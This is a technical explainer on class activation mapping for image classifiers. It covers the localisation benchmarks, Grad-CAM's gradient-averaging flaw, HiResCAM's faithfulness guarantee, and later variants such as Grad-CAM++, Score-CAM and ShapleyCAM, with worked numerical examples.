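Most of the failures were errors of position. On the validation images, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had a localisation error of 43.0%, but the right class was missing from its top five predictions only 13.2% of the time. In about 30% of images, then, the right class was among the five but the box was wrong. A finer grid reduced the localisation error. The original GoogLeNet, whose last grid is a coarser 7×7, classified better than the rebuilt one but had a localisation error of 49.3%.

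The maps still contained useful information about position. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the boxes were correct for 41.0% of images, compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to these boxes raised species recognition accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%, while cropping to human-drawn boxes raised it to 70.5%.

### Why maps favour the most distinctive part

Many of the wrong boxes cover only part of the object. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, the maps for "hen" and "briard" (a dog breed) highlight the animal's head, and the map for "barbell" highlights the plates.

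This happens because training on image labels rewards a high score for the right class relative to the others. A cell over a briard's face can raise the "briard" score well above those of other breeds, while a cell over its flank might raise the scores of many breeds about equally, and the softmax cancels out that shared increase. The network also doesn't have to respond strongly across the whole object, because the score uses an average, so one cell with a value of 12 adds as much as twelve cells with a value of 1.

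Zhou and colleagues expected average pooling to cover more of the object than max pooling, because every cell that detects part of the object raises the average, while only the highest cell affects the maximum. GoogLeNet's localisation error was 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling, a small difference in the direction they expected.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that image labels alone can't solve object localization in general. A patch of water may be better evidence for "duck" than a patch showing a duck's feet, because so many photographs of ducks are taken on lakes. A map that correctly shows the strength of the evidence will then be higher over the water than over the feet, so any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. They prove that a single threshold can separate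 object from background only if every part of the object is at least as strong a cue as every part of the background. Adding photographs of lakes without ducks would help, as would adding more photographs in which the feet are visible. The proof assumes that each patch is scored by its own content, so it applies less strictly to deep networks, where a cell over the feet can also respond to the rest of the duck.

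A map that highlights only a hen's head, or the water around a duck, scores badly on localisation but may still be faithful.

### Whether later methods did better

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers published a series of methods meant to make the maps cover whole objects. Several hide or erase parts of the image or the grid during training, so that the network has to use other cues. The best reported accuracy with a single guess, which requires both the class and the box to be correct, rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB.

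Choe and colleagues suspected that much of this progress was not real. The task is meant to exclude human-drawn boxes from training, but developers had used boxes to choose their settings, sometimes even the boxes for the test images. Many had also kept a fixed threshold, often 20%. A method that spreads out the map produces a larger box at that threshold, even if lowering the threshold on the original map would have given an equally good one. Papers and code also differed in how they scaled the maps. In the 2×2 example, only one cell exceeds 0.2 when the values are divided by the maximum, but three do when the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

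To make the comparison fair, they tuned every method on the same small set of images annotated with boxes or outlines, with 10 images per class for ImageNet. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method, on three network designs and three datasets, and scored each at its best threshold. They measured only whether the map for the correct class located the object, so classification errors did not count. They also tested two simple baselines, a blob in the centre of every image and a network trained directly on the small annotated set.

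*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) extends the researchers' earlier paper and revises its measure to average over three levels of strictness for boxes. It also evaluates each network at the end of training instead of at its best point during training, which the researchers had come to regard as partly luck.

| Average score over all networks and datasets | Original test | Extended version |
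|---|---|---|
| Blob in the centre | 52.3 | 50.5 |
| Class activation mapping | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Best of five later methods | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Network trained on the small annotated set | 75.7 | 72.3 |

In the original test, the five later methods ranged from 1.1 points below class activation mapping to 0.2 above it. In the extended version, all five were worse on average, by between 0.5 and 3.7 points. The centre blob, which ignores the picture, scored 52.5 on ImageNet in the original test, compared with 63.5 for class activation mapping, so most of that score can be reached without using the picture. Training on boxes is probably better when even a few per class are available, though on ImageNet it took 8 to 10 images per class to beat class activation mapping.

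Later work has found modest gains for convolutional networks. Oh and Noh's extra output layer improved class activation mapping on ImageNet by between 0.25 and 1.5 points on the revised measure, depending on the network. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) compared eight methods after a larger search over settings. On ImageNet, class activation mapping scored 64.1%, and four later convolutional methods scored between 60.6% and 65.1%. Three methods built on vision transformers, a newer type of network, scored between 61.8% and 70.1%. On CUB, these three scored between 90% and 92%, compared with 70.4% for class activation mapping. Because the underlying network changed along with the method, the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused this large improvement.

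Murtaza and colleagues also object that Choe's protocol still relies on boxes, which people who use these methods usually lack. When they chose the trained network by its classification accuracy and let a standard algorithm set the threshold, class activation mapping fell to about 47% on ImageNet and 29% on CUB. Both figures are below the centre blob's scores in Choe's original test, although the blob's threshold was chosen with boxes. Using boxes generated automatically with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, brought the scores back up to 63.9% and 68.0%. The scores had fallen partly because localisation and classification develop at different times. On CUB, localisation peaked early in training and then declined while classification was still improving, so the network that classified best did not produce the maps that best matched the birds.

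## Grad-CAM and the error its averaging introduces

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses gradients in place of the final-layer weights used in class activation mapping. Any network that gradient descent can train has gradients, so Selvaraju and colleagues could draw maps for image classifiers, captioning networks and question-answering networks without changing or retraining them. But Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, so it can highlight parts of the image that had no effect on the score.

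### From a class score to a heat map

To make a map, the user chooses a convolutional layer, usually the last one, and an output to explain. For a classifier, the output is normally a class score before the softmax. For a captioning network, it can be the log-probability of a caption. After the network processes the image, a backward pass from the output to the chosen layer gives a gradient for every channel in every grid cell. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 512 channels on a 14×14 grid, so the pass gives 100,352 gradients.

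Grad-CAM reduces these to one weight per channel by averaging over each feature map. As before, let $A_k(x)$ be the value of channel $k$ in cell $x$, $N$ the number of cells and $S_c$ the score for class $c$. The channel's weight is

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x)}$$

A positive weight means that raising the channel slightly, by the same amount in every cell, would raise the class score. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results in each cell and applies a ReLU:

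$$G_c(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(x)\Big)$$

For VGG-16, this leaves 196 numbers. The program rescales them to run from 0 to 1, upsamples the grid and overlays it in colour on the photograph. This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Covering patches of the image one at a time is much slower, because every patch needs its own forward pass.

Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they wanted to show only the evidence for a class and thought negative cells probably belonged to other objects. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a map that highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class.

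Rescaling hides how strong the evidence is. The Grad-CAM paper describes a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat that was altered imperceptibly until VGG-16 gave the class "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the "boxer" map still highlighted the dog. The paper presents this as robustness to adversarial noise. It also means that the map for a class with almost no probability can look as strong as the map for a confident prediction.

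### When Grad-CAM equals class activation mapping

Suppose a network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, which gives channel $k$ the weight $w_k^c$ for class $c$. Each of the channel's $N$ cells contributes $1/N$ of its value to the average, so the gradient of the class score is $w_k^c/N$ in every cell. Because these gradients are identical, their average is also $w_k^c/N$. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the class activation map divided by $N$, and the rescaling removes this constant.

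In the 2×2 class activation mapping example, the two channels have weights of 3 and −1, so their gradients are 0.75 and −0.25 in all four cells. The Grad-CAM map before the ReLU is 3, 0, 0 and −2, which matches the contributions worked out earlier.

ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all have this ending, but the equality holds only at their last convolutional layer. In earlier layers, the gradients for one channel generally differ from cell to cell, and averaging discards the differences. In a 200-layer ResNet, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps located a cat and a dog correctly throughout the final stage, where the grid is coarsest, but not in earlier stages. They attribute such failures to the smaller receptive fields and less meaningful features of earlier layers. The averaging may also contribute, but their pictures don't show whether it does.

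### How well the original maps located objects

In their localisation test on ImageNet, Selvaraju and colleagues used the part of the map above 15% of its maximum to draw each box. They compared Grad-CAM with class activation mapping, with pixel gradients, and with c-MWP, which passes a class score backwards through the network as a series of probabilities. The last column below is calculated from the first two columns of figures.

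| Method | Wrong class, one guess | Wrong class or box, one guess | Wrong class or box, five guesses | Box right when first guess at class was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 30.4% | 56.5% | 46.4% | 62% |
| Class activation mapping, rebuilt VGG-16 | 33.4% | 57.2% | 45.1% | 64% |
| Pixel gradients, VGG-16 | 30.4% | 61.1% | 51.5% | 56% |
| c-MWP, VGG-16 | 30.4% | 70.9% | 63.0% | 42% |

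Grad-CAM had the lowest error with one guess, but class activation mapping did better with five. Grad-CAM's small lead with one guess came from classification, because the unmodified VGG-16 named more objects correctly than the one rebuilt for class activation mapping. When the class was right, class activation mapping drew a correct box slightly more often. The comparison therefore supports using Grad-CAM to keep a better classifier, but it is not evidence that Grad-CAM's maps locate objects better.

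Grad-CAM had a clearer advantage when the maps were used as rough starting points to train another network to outline objects. In the later version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues report that the resulting outlines overlapped human-drawn ones by 49.6% with Grad-CAM and 44.6% with class activation mapping. Results outside classification were mixed. For a captioning network, they made a map for each word that named a visible object, and the brightest point fell on the right kind of object 30.0% of the time. For a question-answering network, the rank correlation between the maps and the effect of covering patches of the image was 0.60, compared with 0.42 for guided backpropagation.

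The group also tested variations of the method, analysing only one crop of each image. Unmodified Grad-CAM had a localisation error of 59.7% with one guess. Removing the ReLU raised it to 75.0%, and using the largest gradient in each feature map instead of the average raised it to 60.0%. Taking the absolute value of the gradients lowered it to 58.2%, even though this treats evidence against a class as evidence for it. Selvaraju and colleagues note that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class of object, so confusing classes adds little to a map's error. A change that makes a map less faithful can therefore improve its localisation score.

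### What averaging does to the gradients

The flaw appears even with one channel and two cells. Let the channel have a value of 1 in both cells, and let the class score be 4 times the first value plus 0 times the second. The score is 4, and all of it comes from the first cell. The gradients are 4 and 0, which average to 2, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a value of 2. It highlights the second cell as strongly as the first, although changing the second cell would not affect the score.

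Other values make the error worse:

| Cell values | Weights in the class score | Actual contributions | Grad-CAM before the ReLU | Grad-CAM after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 1, 3 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| 1, 1 | 4, −4 | 4, −4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, −3 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the second row, the irrelevant cell looks three times as important as the one that produced the whole score. In the third, strong evidence for the class in one place cancels strong evidence against it in another, leaving a blank map. In the last row, the first cell produced the entire score, but the map is blank because of a negative weight in a cell where the channel wasn't active.

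Draelos and Carin describe the general problem. Each channel contributes its feature map, multiplied by a single number, to the Grad-CAM map. That number can scale the feature map's pattern, or invert it if negative, but can't change its shape. If the network uses a channel differently at different positions, the Grad-CAM map therefore shows where the channel was active, which may not be where its activity mattered.

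### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each gradient by the value in the same cell and only then adds up the channels:

$$H_c(x) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x)}\, A_k(x)$$

For the first row of the table, this gives the correct values, 4 and 0. The program then applies a ReLU to the map, rescales it and enlarges it, as in Grad-CAM. HiResCAM stands for High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping, but its grid is no finer than Grad-CAM's.

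The proof that HiResCAM is faithful covers networks in which one linear layer follows the last convolutional layer. In the general case, this layer has a separate weight $w_k^c(x)$ for every channel in every cell, so the class score is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_x \sum_k w_k^c(x)\, A_k(x)$$

The gradient of the score with respect to $A_k(x)$ is $w_k^c(x)$, so the HiResCAM formula gives $\sum_k w_k^c(x) A_k(x)$, which is exactly what cell $x$ contributes to the score. The cell values add up to the class score minus the bias. Grad-CAM replaces each $w_k^c(x)$ with its average over the grid, so its values generally don't match anything the network computes.

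When global average pooling is followed by a linear layer, $w_k^c(x)$ equals $w_k^c/N$ everywhere, so HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and class activation mapping all give the same map.

The guarantee can fail if there is a hidden layer between the grid and the score. Suppose a cell has the value $a$ and the class score is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$. The score is 1 when $a$ is 2 and would be 0 if $a$ were 0, so the score depends entirely on this cell. But at $a = 2$ a small change in $a$ does not affect the score, so the gradient is 0 and both methods leave the cell blank. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that reliably distinguishes classes and is guaranteed, for every kind of network, to highlight only the locations the network used. For sensitive applications, they recommend choosing a network with a single linear layer at the end.

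To measure how far Grad-CAM departs from the true contributions in trained networks, they rebuilt a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, so that the last convolutional layer fed directly into one fully connected layer. They trained both further on 7,087 photographs from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes of objects, and tested them on another 1,449. For the ResNet, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, as the proof guarantees for any photographs. The distances confirm that the error occurs in ordinary trained networks, but they don't measure how often it would mislead someone looking at the maps.

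Grad-CAM nevertheless covered the objects slightly better. With the best threshold for each method and class, its average overlap with the human-drawn outlines was 31.8% on the ResNet, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet, the figures were 29.4% and 28.9%. When Draelos and Carin showed people pairs of maps without naming the methods, viewers more often called Grad-CAM's highlights bigger and smoother for most classes, and more focused on the object.

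The two-cell example suggests why. If a channel responds to fur on both the head and the flank of a dog, but the final layer gives it weight only at the head, HiResCAM highlights the head. Grad-CAM spreads the weight over both, so it covers more of the dog but includes the flank, which the score did not depend on. The same spreading can make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong object. In two examples from chest CT scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for a lung abnormality, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

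### Highlights in a region that cannot affect the score

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested for the flaw on networks in which they had blocked part of the image from affecting the class scores. Any highlight in that part is therefore an error.

They began with a theorem about an untrained network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU, a max-pooling layer and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid to zero and drew all the other weights, including the filters, at random from a bell curve centred on zero. They proved that, with more than 20 filters, the Grad-CAM value averaged over all the random draws is positive in every cell whose patch of the image is not completely black, including cells in the lower half. The guaranteed minimum for this average is higher for brighter patches and grows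 roughly with the square root of the number of filters.

The proof starts from the averaging step, which makes each channel's Grad-CAM weight an average of random weights. Half of those weights are zero, but their average is almost never exactly zero. Grad-CAM applies this average to the whole feature map, including the half that has no effect on the network's output. The weighted sum in an active cell is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the expected value is positive. The calculation doesn't depend on which half the cell is in, so a given patch has the same expected value in both halves.

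This is weaker evidence than it may sound, because any quantity that varies symmetrically around zero has a positive average after a ReLU. In a single untrained network, an active cell in the lower half still has about an even chance of being blank. An untrained network also has no learned decision to explain. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only the start of training, and they also tested a trained network.

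For this they modified VGG-16 by removing its last pooling layer, which leaves a 14×14 grid, and permanently setting to zero every weight from the bottom nine rows of that grid to the first fully connected layer. The cells in the remaining five rows have large receptive fields. By the receptive-field formula, those in the fifth row extend down to the 170th of the image's 224 rows of pixels, so only the bottom 54 rows, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

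The network still classified well after training on ImageNet. Its top guess was right 66.5% of the time and the right class was among its top five 87.0% of the time, compared with 71.5% and 90.4% for the same network with no weights removed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell only slightly because the object is usually in the centre of ImageNet photographs.

They then made two sets of images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. The join is obvious, so for STACK-GEN they had an image generator draw one animal above another of the same kind, then cropped the results so that one animal was mostly in the cut-off zone. In both sets, the zone contains features that should activate the channels for the predicted class.

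For each map, the table compares the L2 norm of the cut-off zone with that of the whole map, giving the first as a percentage of the second, averaged over the images. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
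| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Each percentage is the square root of the zone's share of the map's summed squared values, not a share of the highlighted area. Grad-CAM's score of 22.7% means that about 5% of that sum lies in the zone. A uniform map would score 49%, because the zone covers 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM therefore put much less colour in the zone than a uniform map would, but all of that colour was wrong. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a uniform map.

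The other methods differ from Grad-CAM in how they choose each channel's weight, and some don't use gradients at all. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that all of them except HiResCAM apply one weight to an entire feature map. Methods that do this can't avoid the problem, because a single weight, however well chosen, can't represent a channel that matters in the top rows and has no effect in the bottom ones.

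The experiment is also deliberately severe. Ordinary networks don't have a band of weights fixed at zero, and few photographs have a second animal of the same species in a region the network can't use. The result shows that these methods can highlight irrelevant regions in a realistic classifier, but 22% is not an estimate of their usual error.

### What HiResCAM's perfect score leaves out

HiResCAM scored zero because the gradient is zero in every cell whose outgoing weights are zero, whatever the later layers do. The modified VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so the proof of faithfulness doesn't apply to it, and the test doesn't show whether HiResCAM's values in the upper rows are right.

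HiResCAM also made the opposite error. Its map is blank from about the 89th row of pixels downwards, which is 61% of the image, although only 24% is cut off from the score. The rows in between can affect the score through the large receptive fields of the cells above them. Their influence probably fades towards the edge of those fields, so the map may be nearly right around row 170 but is likely to be wrong around row 89. The error comes from how the map is overlaid on the image, not from the multiplication in each cell. Each cell's value is laid over the patch beneath it, but the cell also depends on pixels further away, so a blank area in a HiResCAM overlay doesn't prove that the pixels there had no effect.

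### When the choice of method matters

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at the last convolutional layer of an unmodified ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet. Their maps can differ for VGG and AlexNet, for networks that flatten the last grid into a list, and at earlier layers. The size of the difference depends on how much a channel's gradients vary between cells.

Sometimes the difference is small. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) applied both methods to networks that classify malware using images made from the program files. It describes the differences as negligible and uses only Grad-CAM for its measurements, but it shows side-by-side maps for just two samples. Small differences would be expected if the gradients were nearly uniform, and they don't show that the methods would agree on other networks.

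Averaging is a bigger concern when the object fills only a few cells, since the gradients from the rest of the grid then dominate each channel's weight. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife monitoring, chose HiResCAM and a related method, LayerCAM, for aerial photographs in which the animals are often small, faint or partly hidden. It applied them to an object detector, where HiResCAM's guarantee holds only if the steps between the chosen layer and the class score are linear.

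Few researchers have adopted HiResCAM's correction. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) lists 31,032 citations for Grad-CAM and 174 for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM is four years older, and many papers cite it without using it, but the gap is still very large. The same paper describes HiResCAM's advantage as greater detail, which is what the name suggests. Someone who finds Grad-CAM's maps detailed enough could easily conclude they have no reason to switch, even for a network where the two methods highlight different parts of the image.

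## Other ways of weighting and sharpening the maps

Most of the dozens of published Grad-CAM variants address one of two problems. Averaging gradients is a crude way to weight each channel, and a grid of 49 or 196 cells is too coarse to show fine detail.

### Grad-CAM++ and parts that fill few cells

Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid, so a channel that matters in only a few cells gets a small weight. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Grad-CAM++* with three feature maps of 80 cells each. Parts of an object activate 15 cells in the first map, 4 in the second and 2 in the third. The gradient is 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest part almost vanishes from the heat map, although each of its cells matters as much as any other active cell. The same can happen when a photograph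 shows several objects of one class that activate different channels.

Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients and multiplies each positive one by a coefficient before adding them up. The coefficients come from the second and third derivatives of the score, which describe how the gradient itself changes. In a network built from linear layers and ReLUs these derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the method first applies an exponential function to the class score. The higher derivatives then reduce to powers of the ordinary gradient, and one backward pass is enough. If $g_k(x)$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to channel $k$ in cell $x$, the channel's weight is

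$$\sum_x \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(g_k(x))}{2 + g_k(x)\sum_y A_k(y)}$$

times a factor that is the same for every channel. In the example, the weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4. The largest is now less than twice the smallest, instead of 7.5 times.

This correction distorts maps that were already exact. Suppose one channel at the end of ResNet-50 contributes 8 to the class score and another contributes 0.5. Grad-CAM++ counts them as 0.8 and 0.2, turning a 16-fold difference into a fourfold one. Ignoring negative gradients also removes evidence against the class that would otherwise cancel evidence for it. If a cell has a value of 4 in a channel with weight 3 and 12 in a channel with weight −1, the two contributions cancel and the cell adds nothing to the score, but Grad-CAM++ highlights it. *FD-CAM* (2022) cautions that higher derivatives may also be unstable to compute, although the exponential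 shortcut avoids computing them directly.

### Removing a channel or masking the image

Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy introduced in 2020, uses no gradients. It sets one feature map to zero, reruns the rest of the network and records how far the class score falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues define the feature map's weight as this fall divided by the original score. The method works in the earlier example where the class score was $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$ and gradient-based maps left the decisive cell blank. Setting the feature map to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0, so its weight is 1.

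Ablation-CAM fails when one channel can substitute for another. If the score is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ and both values are 1, removing either channel leaves the score at 1. Both channels therefore get a weight of zero, although removing them together would lower the score to 0. It also differs from class activation mapping on networks where the latter is exact, because the drop in score already reflects how active the channel was, and the method then multiplies that drop by the feature map. In the 2×2 example, where the exact map has 12 in one corner and −8 in the other, Ablation-CAM gives 12 and −16.

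*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) masks the image instead. It enlarges each feature map to the image's size, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, which darkens the areas where the channel was inactive. The network then scores each darkened image for the chosen class. A softmax across the channels turns these scores into weights, and the heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps.

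The Score-CAM paper argues against gradients partly with an example of three feature maps, to which Grad-CAM gave weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The map with the highest weight raised the class score least when it was used to mask the image. This shows that the two measures can disagree, but not that masking is right. A gradient measures how the score responds to small changes in a feature map computed from the full image, whereas masking produces a mostly dark image unlike those in training. The mask also keeps the pixels beneath the map's active cells, which in a deep network may not be the pixels that activated them. Because Score-CAM applies a softmax to its weights, they are all positive, and no channel can count against the class.

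Wang and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They masked each photograph with its map, blacking out half the pixels. The class score fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. But the test resembles the way Score-CAM chooses its weights, so it favours Score-CAM.

Masking is also slow, because every channel needs its own pass through the whole network. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, reports that Score-CAM took over 32 hours to process 50,000 photographs with ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM took 30 minutes. Ablation-CAM needs as many passes, but only through the layers after the chosen one. That may be why *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* calls it fast while Cai groups it with the slow methods.

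### Leaving out the class

*Eigen-CAM* (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) uses neither gradients nor class scores. It computes the first principal component of the feature maps, the combination of channels that captures the most variation across the grid. The heat map shows how strongly that combination is present in each cell. Muhammad and Yeasin present not relying on class scores as an advantage, because the map stays the same when the fully connected layers misclassify the image.

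For the same reason, Eigen-CAM's map for "dog" is identical to its map for "cat". The map shows the dominant pattern in the grid, which is often the main object, so it can help find objects. It can't explain a decision, because its calculation doesn't depend on the decision. This is also why Eigen-CAM did so badly on the images with a region that could not affect the score.

### Sharing the score fairly between cells

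Cai looked for a principle for determining the right values and chose the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's result among its players. A player's share is the amount the result rises when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. The shares add up to the difference between the full team's result and the result with no players.

To calculate Shapley values, Cai treats each cell of the grid, with all its channels, as a player and the network's output as the result. An exact calculation for a 7×7 grid would need the output for all 2⁴⁹ (about 563 trillion) subsets of cells, so he approximates. The simplest approximation treats the output as linear near the grid's actual values. Each cell then contributes its gradient times its value, regardless of the order in which cells are added, which is the HiResCAM formula. Grad-CAM replaces the gradients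 with their average and so loses the link to Shapley values. Cai sees some benefit in averaging, since gradients can be noisy and the feature maps are more dependable.

A better approximation allows for the gradient changing as cells join. Let $X$ be the list of all values in the grid, $g$ the list of gradients and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. The weights are then

$$g - \tfrac{1}{2}HX$$

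which is the gradient that the approximation predicts for a grid at half its actual strength. For example, suppose the score is the product of two cells with values 2 and 3. Multiplying gradient by value gives each cell 6, a total of 12, although the score is only 6. The corrected weights give each cell 3.

Cai's main method, ShapleyCAM, averages these corrected weights over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does, so its cell values are not Shapley values. A variant called ShapleyCAM-H keeps the weights separate. Both need one more backward pass than Grad-CAM, and ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes on the 50,000 photographs. The correction makes little difference in ResNet-50, whose class score is linear in the last grid, so it has no second derivatives there. The small difference that remains arises because Cai chose to explain the class score plus the logarithm of the class's probability. ShapleyCAM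 scored 78.77 and Grad-CAM 78.64 out of 100 on a composite measure of map quality.

| Method | What determines the weights | Passes per image for ResNet-50 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of each channel | 1 forward, 1 backward | Ignores differences between cells |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 1 forward, 1 backward | Ignores evidence against the class |
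| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score without the channel | 1 forward, 2,048 partial forward | Misses channels that can replace each other |
| Score-CAM | Score of the image masked by the feature map | About 2,050 forward | Slow, and relies on unnatural images |
| Eigen-CAM | Dominant pattern in the feature maps | 1 forward | Same map for every class |
| ShapleyCAM | Gradients and second derivatives | 1 forward, 2 backward | Misses cells whose effect has levelled off |

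### Drawing maps from earlier layers

Better channel weights do not make the grid any finer. The third stage of ResNet-50 has 16 times as many cells as the last, but Grad-CAM's averaging does more damage there. LayerCAM, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, multiplies each value by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, but first sets negative gradients to zero:

$$L_c(x) = \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x)}\Big) A_k(x)$$

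Users can combine the maps from several layers, taking outlines from the early ones and the identity of the object from the late ones.

The finer maps are less specific to the class. An early channel that detects edges responds to both a dog and the chair behind it, so only the gradients can separate the two, and gradients are noisier in early layers. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that if a network relies on the wrong evidence, higher resolution may only show that evidence in greater detail.

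LayerCAM also shares Grad-CAM++'s problem with negative gradients. An active cell usually has some channels with positive gradients, so it gets a positive value for almost any class. Cai takes a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat and shows maps for the class the network considered least likely, an orchid. A good map for that class would not focus on the animals. He concludes that LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ tend to highlight the foreground whatever the class, which makes them good at locating objects but unreliable as explanations.

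Other methods get finer maps without using early layers. Augmented Grad-CAM combines coarse maps from several transformed copies of the image. F-CAM adds a decoder trained to produce a full-size map. The map's boundaries are sharper, but some of that sharpness comes from the decoder's training rather than the classifier.

### Enlarging the grid

Most programs enlarge the map by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells' values. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, object that this doesn't reflect which pixels a cell depends on. They instead spread each cell's value over the image as a Gaussian as wide as the cell's effective receptive field. For VGG-16 they measured a standard deviation of about 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically, or two cells of its 14×14 grid. A single cell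 then colours a spot about 75 pixels wide, a third of the width of the image, measured at half the spot's peak brightness.

The result is blurrier than a bilinear map but shows the resolution more accurately, and it avoids the crosses and diamonds that bilinear interpolation can produce. In the experiment with the cut-off region, it would have spread some colour into the rows that HiResCAM wrongly left blank. It can't correct a cell that depends on a distant part of a particular image, because the width is an average over many images.

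Kim and colleagues tested the two ways of enlarging the maps. For each map, they kept only the highest-ranked half of the image's pixels and measured how much the network's confidence fell.

| Formula for the map | Fall with bilinear upsampling | Fall with Gaussian upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.9% | 43.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.6% | 47.8% |
| Gradient times value in each cell, no ReLU | 79.2% | 39.9% |

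The last row contains both the best and the worst result in the table, using the same cell values. Kim and colleagues explain that averaging the gradients already smooths a map, so Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ gain little from more smoothing. The difference may also be so large because a smooth map keeps connected areas of the photograph, while a rough one keeps scattered fragments that the network may not recognise even if they cover the right evidence. A comparison of two methods can therefore partly measure how smooth their maps are.

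### Scaling each map to its own maximum

Rescaling a map so that its highest value becomes 1 can make weak evidence look strong, as with the "boxer" map for the altered photograph. It can also hide evidence that is spread over many cells. Suppose one cell contributes 20 to the class score and 30 others contribute 2 each. The 30 cells provide three quarters of the total, but they appear at only 10% of the colour scale, and a threshold of 15% or 20% removes them.

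Another problem with Score-CAM is that it rescales every feature map before using it as a mask, so a channel that peaks at 0.1 darkens the image in the same way as one that peaks at 10. A later version, ScoreCAM++, passes the values through a function that separates strong activations from weak ones more sharply. CAPE expresses the contributions of regions as probabilities, so users can compare them across classes. Drawing related maps on the same colour scale is a simpler way to make them comparable.

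### Comparing a class with its closest rivals

The maps for two similar species of bird often look alike, because most of the evidence for one is also evidence for the other. *Finer-CAM* (2025) traces this to the choice of what to explain, and not to how the maps are computed. It replaces the class score $S_c$ with

$$S_c - \gamma S_d$$

where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the ordinary map.

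Suppose a cell over the breast adds 5 to the score of both species, while a cell over the wing adds 3 to the first and 1 to the second. The ordinary map for the first species gives the breast 5 and the wing 3. With $\gamma = 1$, the breast gets 0 and the wing gets 2. Both maps are correct, but the ordinary map shows where the first species' score came from, while the other shows what raised that score above the second species' score.

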